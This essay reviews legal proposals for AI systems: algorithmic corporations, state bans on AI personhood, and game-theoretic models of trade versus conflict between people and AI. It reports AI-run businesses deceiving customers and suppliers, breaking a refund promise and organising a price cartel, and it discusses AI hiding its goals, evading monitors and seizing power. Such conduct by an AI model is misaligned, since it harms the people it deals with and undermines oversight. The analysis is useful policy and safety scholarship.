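Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Identified humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners, and a sale of ownership would take effect only once it was recorded there. The owners would have limited liability, but courts could still take their personal property if they had left the company with too little money or used it for fraud.

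An A-corp would act through digital certificates. The owner gives an AI manager a secret key, which works like an unforgeable signature. The manager can issue more limited keys to other AI systems. One might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. When an AI agent asks a bank to move money, the bank checks the key against the public register in a fraction of a second, without needing to know whether this is the same agent as yesterday. If the key is valid, the act counts as the company's, and the company can't plead that a subordinate exceeded its orders. Investigators can later follow the chain of keys back to the owner.

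For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power for nearly any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. An AI managing the company would therefore have good reason to give broad powers only to systems that share its goals. Suppose the copy of a model that controls the company has orders to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy has orders to book the flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second only compare taxi prices until it proves reliable, much as human founders limit what new employees can do.

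Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI system, and rival systems inside one company will then each spend its money on their own goals until it can't pay for computing power and shuts down. Over time, this selection should leave companies that act as if they had a single set of goals. Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to take precautions against harming people, even if no system inside them cares about the law, because damages would cost them resources.

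Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this mechanism in a footnote. The AI manager will protect the company's money only if some of it will serve the manager's own goals. A human owner would rather take the profits as dividends, and if the owner takes them all, the AI has nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners may find it worthwhile to pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets as they like. Many owners would find this arrangement strange, and regulators might object to it.

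Market selection is also slow, and it rewards profit regardless of who gets hurt. A badly organised company fails only after it runs out of money, and by then it may already have caused an accident. Selection favours lawful companies only where breaking the law usually costs more than it earns.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some AI agents will present false credentials, money launderers will prefer partners who don't ask for them, and other businesses will find it convenient not to know. They therefore want laws that require AI agents to act through a registered A-corp for anything economically significant, and that require businesses to check that the agents they deal with do so. A lighter version of these laws would start with finance, healthcare and other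 risky fields.

They also consider an AI system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to rebel. An A-corp would give such a system wealth, which seems to count against the idea. They answer that the wealth would at least be visible and within reach of a court, that a lawful way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to defend the institutions they profit from. These safeguards help most against an AI that isn't yet much stronger than its rivals.

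### The fear of an AI oligarchy

If A-corps succeed, they will get rich, and AI systems could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, a good part of the returns from automation may go instead to the few companies that develop the technology. A government could tax A-corps and pass the money on to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. People work less when taxes reduce their reward, but an AI system may have no use for leisure, so taxing A-corps might do less economic damage than taxing people. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries, let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of good conduct, or require developers to vary their training methods so that the models don't all have the same goals.

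This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that refusing legal status to AI would keep wealth evenly spread, but a weaker answer to the fear itself, since every remedy on the list needs a legislature willing to pass it. For quite a while, the oligarchs in this scenario would probably be the human owners of successful A-corps, who would have votes, lawyers and plenty of money with which to oppose the tax.

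### AI systems in business

Most of the evidence on how AI systems run businesses comes from very small ones. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took orders, but the shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

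The shop did better later that year, when newer models ran it with a second AI system as chief executive, and it mostly made a profit. Its AI managers were still poor at spotting legal problems. They were ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away a games console and used forged board documents to strip the AI chief executive of its authority. An A-corp's certificates would have exposed the forgery, but they wouldn't have stopped people from talking an AI manager with a valid key into a bad deal.

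Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, then the best result. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing AI-run machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

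The model may have realised that this was a simulation, and it faced no legal penalty for its actions. It is also several releases old, and newer models may be more honest, or just harder to catch. But the result counts against the argument from selection, because the most successful manager was also the one that organised a cartel. Arbel and colleagues cite a similar case, in which AI agents trained to trade shares began pushing up a price and selling to latecomers, though no one had asked them to.

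### Chesterman's objection

Chesterman thinks the comparison with corporations fails before any of these legal mechanisms apply. A corporation is a collection of people whose decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system is something people have made, and even its makers may not understand why it acted. Treating it as a person could therefore let the people responsible for it avoid that responsibility, which is the opposite of what supporters of the idea intend.

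Chesterman adds that AI systems don't need legal status to do business. American law already recognises contracts that software makes for its users. Users are bound even when the software makes a mistake, much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen. Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that argue otherwise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Chesterman would add traceable code, strict duties of oversight and a requirement that operators have the money to pay for harm.

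Existing law now faces a much larger test. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

Chesterman is right that decisions by a company with no members can't be traced to a person. But he overestimates how well ordinary corporations hold individuals responsible. Prosecutors convicted no individual over PG&E's disasters or the 737 MAX. The A-corp partly answers his objection because it must have human owners. He would also accept corporate structures for AI if any limit on liability were transparent.

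Scholars still disagree about whether the law should ever penalize the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues say it must when the owner took reasonable care and still couldn't have prevented the harm. Strict liability with compulsory insurance would compensate the victims in those cases, but it wouldn't directly change what the AI does. But a developer who has to pay for every such accident can retrain the model, which no court can do to a human offender. As long as developers can do that reliably, Chesterman's approach may be enough.

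Blycha and colleagues propose a middle course in which every AI system would be registered as property tied to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each of the agent's acts against the relevant contracts and laws as it happened, and the agent's authority could be withdrawn at any time. This would provide most of what thin identity provides without letting an AI system own anything. Like the A-corp, the register does little about agents that never register.

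### Bans on AI personhood

Legislators in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have rejected legal status for AI. Tennessee's House passed its bill by 93 votes to 2 on 8 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026), and the governor signed it that month. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. The first of these bills also covered AI but was mainly about the environment and animals.

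AI systems had no legal rights in these states, so the four laws mainly stop judges from recognising any. They leave a large gap because, as AI Frontiers points out, they don't settle whether something that isn't a legal person may run a corporation. An AI running an LLC doesn't need to be a legal person, because the LLC already is one. Tennessee now refuses personhood to AI but still grants it to organisations governed by software.

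Bills in Ohio and Missouri would close much of this gap. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. AI systems couldn't own property or bear liability, and the owner or user would be responsible for any harm an AI system caused. Developers would be liable for defects, and calling a system "aligned" wouldn't excuse anyone from liability. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* is almost identical.

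Both bills also deal with companies that hide AI risks in a subsidiary. A victim could hold the parent company liable by showing, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages. This is a sensible answer to a weakness of limited liability, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness.

The ban on AI managers is hard to enforce. A company can keep a human manager who follows every recommendation the software makes, without ever appointing the software as manager. A company might also try to escape a bad contract by arguing that the AI manager that agreed to it never validly held the job. Courts usually decide who may manage a company under the law of the state where it is registered, so a Delaware LLC might be able to do business in Ohio with an AI manager despite the ban.

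Neither bill seems close to becoming law. In September 2026, AI Frontiers did not count Missouri among the states with a ban. In November, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio was unlikely to adopt any AI rules before its lawmakers' December deadline. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and can't be used to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

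Supporters of these laws give different reasons. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that only humans are made in the image of God. Cody Maynard, who introduced a similar bill in Oklahoma, says that AI is a tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wants to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI, a secular reason close to Chesterman's point. Oklahoma's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March. Another argument is that a dangerous AI system could use property and contract rights to gain wealth and power, and that its owner could copy it to create any number of legal persons.

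Opponents mostly object that the bans are too broad and permanent. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, call the Ohio bill overbroad. The bill defines AI as any software that can simulate humanlike functions such as problem solving, including by following fixed rules, so it covers a chess program as well as an advanced agent. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* criticizes the laws for having no expiry date or procedure for scientific review, and suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. An animal rights group has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it interferes with the judges' role. The case was still pending in June 2026.

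The case for keeping liability with people is currently strong, because developers and owners can pay and AI systems can't. That doesn't require a permanent ban on AI legal personhood, and a rule that humans always pay for harm caused by AI would help victims more than a declaration that software has no feelings. AI Frontiers instead recommends narrow rules, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts, and small trials of limited legal status. Laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee rule out trials that make an AI system a legal person, but they may allow trials in which an AI system runs an ordinary company.

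## Whether trade and law still protect people once AI does not need them

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if AI systems owned things, which the states that have banned AI personhood want to prevent. They would give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property, and bring tort claims against those who wrongfully injure them, all of which corporations already have. Their proposal borrows more directly from company law than any of the other optimistic proposals, and it addresses the hard case, in which the AI's goals conflict with people's.

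They think an AI system with nothing to lose is dangerous, and that trade would give it something to lose. This reason doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

### Why both sides attack

At present an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system pursuing unwanted goals will usually retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts would take the developer's side. A system that can plan ahead will expect this.

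Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game that people and AI play once. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently taking power away from people. In the table, the first number in each cell is the people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
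|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI leaves people alone, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking, and the AI can reason in the same way. The result is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

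The dilemma depends only on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size. The ranking depends mainly on the assumptions that the winner gets the loser's resources, that fighting destroys a lot, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. If defence were easy, the dilemma might disappear. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

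Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to delete it might help a little, but keeping the promise would leave people worse off, so they would be tempted to break it later. The promise also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to leave the AI with more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting back. They would then keep less than 2,999, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

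A treaty not to attack would fail because, if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

### How repeated trade changes the game

Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each side gains 3 from a completed trade, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade again the next day, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so a side that expects at least that many trades does better by keeping the peace.

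This calculation treats a trade in ten years' time as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, then even an endless series is worth only

3/(1 − *d*).

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day could discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but one that traded once a month could discount it by only about 0.7 per cent a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next year would discount the future far more steeply than that.

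Even when trade is worth more than conquest, peace isn't guaranteed. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If future trade is worth 10,000, that limit rises to about 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AI is dangerous, partly to show that people mean to trade.

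For trade to keep the peace, it also can't have a known end, a condition Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote. Suppose the AI expects to need people for another 1,000 trades and then never again. The remaining trade is worth 3,000 to it, so it would do better to attack now. People who foresaw this would want to attack even sooner. Peace today therefore depends partly on whether AI will still need people much later.

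### Which AI systems the argument leaves out

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate" power. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. Much stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidates for legal rights are that strong.

They expect the middle range to be wide because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because people don't need chips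 to live.

People and AI systems both need energy, so an AI system that was short of it would compete with every person for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system might take the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve the shortage, perhaps with fusion.

They also want to keep AI systems from outgrowing the middle range. AI systems would have no right to copy themselves, to keep their activities private, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. People might also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Most of these measures slow the AI's growth, and the last would make an attack harmful to the AI itself, but none gives it a reason to trade.

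### Living off property instead of work

People with nothing to sell might still be safe if they own property and the law protects it. In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could use their savings to buy a "comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world. In his 2023 essay, he also relied on self-interest to make AI systems obey the law.

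In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson added that governments should strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts. Later generations, including artificial ones, would then hesitate to break them for fear of weakening the contracts their own society relied on.

Retirees who move abroad can usually leave if they dislike their new country, but people could not leave a world run by robots. The robots could also ruin people without stealing anything. A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that hyperinflation would wipe out people's savings. The commenter also imagined trillions of AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal, and offering to sell it to anyone who still needed it.

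Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) is more concerned with honesty. If an AI system's owner can delete it for having the wrong goals, it has a strong reason to hide them. Barnett imagines an AI about as capable as a person that wants only to make paperclips. Theft or violence could get it shut down, ending its paperclip production, but if it could legally earn money, it could buy paperclips openly. Barnett would combine such freedoms with technical controls, and accepts that the freedoms wouldn't help with an AI that wanted to steal for the sake of stealing.

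In the comments below the post, a critic replied that property rights would shift an AI's temptation to cheat without removing it. An AI that can own property makes more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make still more if it could also secretly start a pandemic. The critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth if some people it deals with died, and that has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so Coffee's deterrence trap for companies would apply to the AI too.

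Barnett answered that people also have conflicting aims and mostly live together peacefully. The critic thinks this is largely because people badly want to fit in, and AI systems may not. That seems a fair point about secret crimes, but it matters less for crimes that are easy to detect, because even a selfish agent can see that it would lose by committing them.

### Why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska

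In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AI systems might protect human property even after human work becomes worthless. He estimates that non-federal property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take it and would easily win the resulting war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because it would destroy everyone's trust in property. He cites Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921 as evidence of what happens when that trust is lost. The government seized industry and crops, and the economy collapsed.

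If AI systems held property under the same law as people, each of them would have to consider whether its own property would be taken next after people lost theirs. Assadi points out that his argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, doesn't depend on AI systems wanting human labour. He also thinks that property rights for AI systems would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If AI systems kept their wages, a developer could recover its costs only by training a system that wanted to pay it back.

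He accepts that the argument fails if a single AI system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, since it would not need to reassure anyone. It could also fail if AI systems cooperated so well that they didn't need property law, or agreed to respect only one another's property. He puts the chance of a runaway cycle of self-improvement in software at 5 to 10 per cent. He expects AI to enter the economy gradually because its abilities are uneven, which would leave plenty of time for its property to become mixed with people's. But scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so fast that there may be less time than he thought.

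Alaska is also an easy case. Alaskans vote, have relatives in other states and live under the same constitution, so seizing their property would obviously threaten Texans. A rule that applies only to human beings may threaten an AI system much less.

### A rule of law that leaves people out

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many competing AI systems, because one might get far ahead or several might merge. But they argue that even a society of AI systems with strict property law needn't include people. The AI systems could take from people without alarming each other, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without his neighbours concluding that he will rob them.

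They add that AI systems may have better ways to judge one another than by how they treat people. They might inspect each other's internal workings, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trusted. People couldn't take part in such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one made to cheat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that legally belongs to mice. Humans have to carry out the mice's decisions, which are measured by the options the mice run across on a board. The humans would predictably end up in charge, though nobody could say when the arrangement would break down.

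But the hen has never owned anything, whereas people already hold most of the world's property through the same registers and courts that AI systems would use. Removing people from that system would mean changing something that works. Assadi also doubts that AI systems could verify each other so easily, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. And he points out that very unequal parties often respect each other's property. Amazon, for example, doesn't take ice cream from someone selling it on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

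However, Amazon and the ice cream seller answer to the same government, and many legal systems in history have protected insiders while taking from others. The East India Company's shareholders drew income from Indian taxes and evidently did not worry that they would be treated like Bengali farmers. Assadi discusses Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees from land that treaties had promised them. He argues that the removal hurt Americans because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. Property law among white Americans nevertheless survived the removal.

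### Mohseni's condition

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks exactly when people remain at least as well off as they were before AI. He treats people and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources people get; the AI gets 1 − *x* |
| *s* | How productive resources are in people's hands (1 before AI) |
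| *x*<sub>h</sub> | The share that makes people exactly as well off as before AI |
| *x̄* | The share needed to keep human work, institutions and infrastructure going |
| *κ* | The AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves of its goal per unit of resources |
| *θ* | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity it would keep without people |
| *γ* | The cost people can impose on the AI if the two sides fail to agree, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
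| *δ* | The fraction of their earlier welfare that people lose if the two sides fail to agree |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| *α* | The AI's alignment, meaning the weight it gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all (*α* = 0) and, for now, that people can't hurt it. Without them it would have all the resources but only a fraction *θ* of its productivity, so it would produce *κθ*. If it gives people a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*.

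People gain only if *x* is greater than *x*<sub>h</sub>, and they can keep working only if *x* is at least *x̄*. A share that suits both sides therefore exists only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Capability has cancelled out. A more capable AI gains more from working with people, but it also achieves more without them, in the same proportion.

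In his calculations, Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, both were 1, so people's welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people reach that level again when 4*x* = 1, so *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.25. If *x̄* is 0.1, *x*<sub>h</sub> is the larger of the two, so a deal is possible only while *θ* is below 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

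At *θ* = 0.5, the AI would produce half as much without people, so it gains by giving them any share under 0.5 that keeps them working. Any share between 0.25 and 0.5 benefits both sides. At *θ* = 0.9, the AI won't give up more than 0.1, which would leave people with about half their earlier welfare. No deal can therefore make both sides better off.

Now suppose people can impose a loss *γ* on the AI in a conflict, measured as a share of everything it could produce. If *θ* is 1, the AI doesn't need people at all, and it will give up a share *x* only if *x* is less than *γ*. People need a share of 0.25, so they must be able to destroy, or credibly threaten to destroy, more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. If *θ* is 0.9, people still contribute something, so a loss above 0.15 is enough. Mohseni doesn't count a deal that rests on threats alone as mutually beneficial, since the AI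 would be better off if people didn't exist.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, but people would lose 30 per cent of their earlier welfare if there were no agreement. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them a share of about 0.15. They would accept because refusing would leave them no better off. They would then be about 30 per cent worse off than before AI, even though the AI needs them.

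### What the model implies about corporations

The model fits corporations quite well if we put a firm in the AI's place, though Mohseni doesn't apply it to them. A traditional firm produces almost nothing without people, so its *θ* is near zero. It can therefore give up almost any share and still be better off than it would be without people, which is a mathematical form of implicit alignment. On this account, people have been able to live with corporations mostly because a corporation's *θ* is so low.

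The model also suggests why corporate history offers so little evidence about how well law works alone. When a court fined PG&E, the company also needed staff, lenders and customers. No court has ever had to restrain a firm that could carry on at full strength after everyone had stopped dealing with it, so every penalty that worked was imposed on a firm that also depended on people.

Companies can treat some people badly even when *θ* is low. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. The East India Company needed farmers in Bengal to pay taxes, but it could do without any particular village. Unions exist largely to deal with this problem, by making it harder for employers to replace workers one at a time.

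An AI-run company wouldn't necessarily have a high *θ* either. It might have no employees and still depend on power stations, chip factories and customers that involve millions of people. The key question is whether AI systems could keep that whole chain going by themselves, and today they almost certainly couldn't. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, which would be a better warning sign than a test of the AI's intelligence.

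### Whether AI would always want more

In Mohseni's model, the AI can use every unit of resources it gets. A real system might have goals it could fully achieve, in which case it would lose nothing by leaving the remaining resources to people. It might also get what it wanted without touching anything people own. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before AI, though not because of trade.

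The assumption matters most for how much alignment people would need once they had no leverage. If *θ* is 1 and people can't hurt the AI, its alignment must be above

*κx*<sub>h</sub>/(*κx*<sub>h</sub> + 0.63).

With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.25, this minimum is about 0.28 when *κ* is 1, 0.80 when *κ* is 10 and 0.98 when *κ* is 100. The exact figures depend on the units we use to measure the two sides' welfare, but the minimum rises with *κ* whichever units we use. A more capable AI gives up more by leaving people a quarter of the world, so it has to care about them more to do so.

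The minimum doesn't rise if the resources people hold become more productive at the same pace. If *s* also grows a hundredfold, people need only a hundredth of the earlier share, and the minimum stays at 0.28. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. He is probably right, but the amount they would still need may be very small compared with what an AI could gather from beyond the Earth. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will have open-ended goals, so his claim that people would need almost perfect alignment is much less certain than his result about trade.

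People may also want to be able to correct an AI system, not just live comfortably beside it. Mohseni shows that this requires some alignment even if the AI has modest goals, because correction could interfere with those goals too.

### Whether AI would stop needing people

Mohseni also assumes without proof that independence rises with capability. For *θ* to reach 1, AI would have to do all the work that people do, and robots would have to mine the materials, make the chips and maintain the power supply. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, as they have in the past, in which case *θ* might never reach 1.

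Trade can fail before *θ* reaches 1. Comparative advantage ensures only that people add something, but in the model trade lasts only if what they add is worth more than the share they need. At *θ* = 0.9, people still add a tenth of the AI's output, which is less than the quarter they need. This is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein, who show that AI might keep hiring people for a very long time but not that the wages would be enough. As Mohseni notes, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, even though tractors and cars didn't make horses useless at every task.

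Growth, by contrast, raises the limit on *θ*. If AI made resources twenty times as productive instead of four times, *x*<sub>h</sub> would be 0.05 and the limit would rise from 0.75 to 0.9. It would stay there unless *x̄* also fell.

If AI's independence does rise, people have reason to act before it gets too high. In a two-stage version of the model, people can halt AI development after the first stage. They halt it if they expect a worse deal later, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would prevent this loss, but it would have to hold against an AI that had since become much stronger, perhaps strong enough to outwit whoever enforced it.

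### Whether AI would act as one

Salib and Goldstein model all AI systems as a single player, as do most of Mohseni's results. Several AI systems might instead compete to work with people, which would raise the price of human help. But Mohseni calculates that competition can raise people's share to at most 1 − *θ*, which is only 0.1 when *θ* = 0.9, so the number of competing AI systems does not affect whether trade can support people.

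Having many systems also creates a new problem. Suppose that well-aligned AI systems give a quarter of their resources to people and misaligned ones give nothing. If systems multiply in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones will spread unless somebody penalises them. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 40 per cent of what those systems have, misaligned systems lose 20 per cent on average. This is less than the 25 per cent that aligned systems give away, so the misaligned ones still spread. If the monitors take 80 per cent instead, the average loss is 40 per cent and misaligned systems die out.

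But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too. With the higher penalty, Mohseni's formula puts the tipping point at 37.5 per cent of systems misaligned, above which there are too few honest monitors to stop them. He therefore wants monitors from outside the population they watch. Developers can also retire a bad AI system and train a better one, which counts as a penalty in Mohseni's model and may be a strong one as long as developers stay in control.

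Some people would also fare better than others. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and in one of Mohseni's examples a group like that stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much sooner. So people could be doing well on average even if most were doing badly.

### Who would enforce the law

Mohseni replies to Hanson and to Salib and Goldstein that a law protects people only if someone enforces it. Once people have no leverage, he argues, enforcement must come either from another AI, which would have to care about people, or from a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment. Law would then depend on alignment and couldn't replace it.

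Mohseni's two-party model leaves out Assadi's suggestion that an AI system might enforce human property rights to keep its own property safe, even if it did not care about people. In the model's terms, other AI systems would impose the cost *γ* on any system that robbed people. That cost could be very large, and it would grow as the enforcers became more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the better reply, which is that AI systems could leave people out of the bargain. Assadi's mechanism works only if removing the rule against robbing people would noticeably weaken the rule against robbing AI systems. It might do so if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, so that nobody could seize one group's wealth without damaging the other's. An A-corp with human owners and an AI manager allowed to spend some of the money would be a small start. Removing the rule that protects people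 would weaken the one that protects AI systems much less if AI systems did business mainly with one another and people's property consisted of land and energy that AI could easily use.

AI systems might also worry about becoming obsolete. If useful agents are allowed to take the property of useless ones, this year's AI systems could lose everything to next year's. That risk would give them a selfish reason to protect everyone who has been overtaken, including people. This argument is close to Hanson's idea of contracts between generations, and it gets stronger the faster AI improves. It would not apply to an AI system powerful enough to prevent anyone from building its successor.
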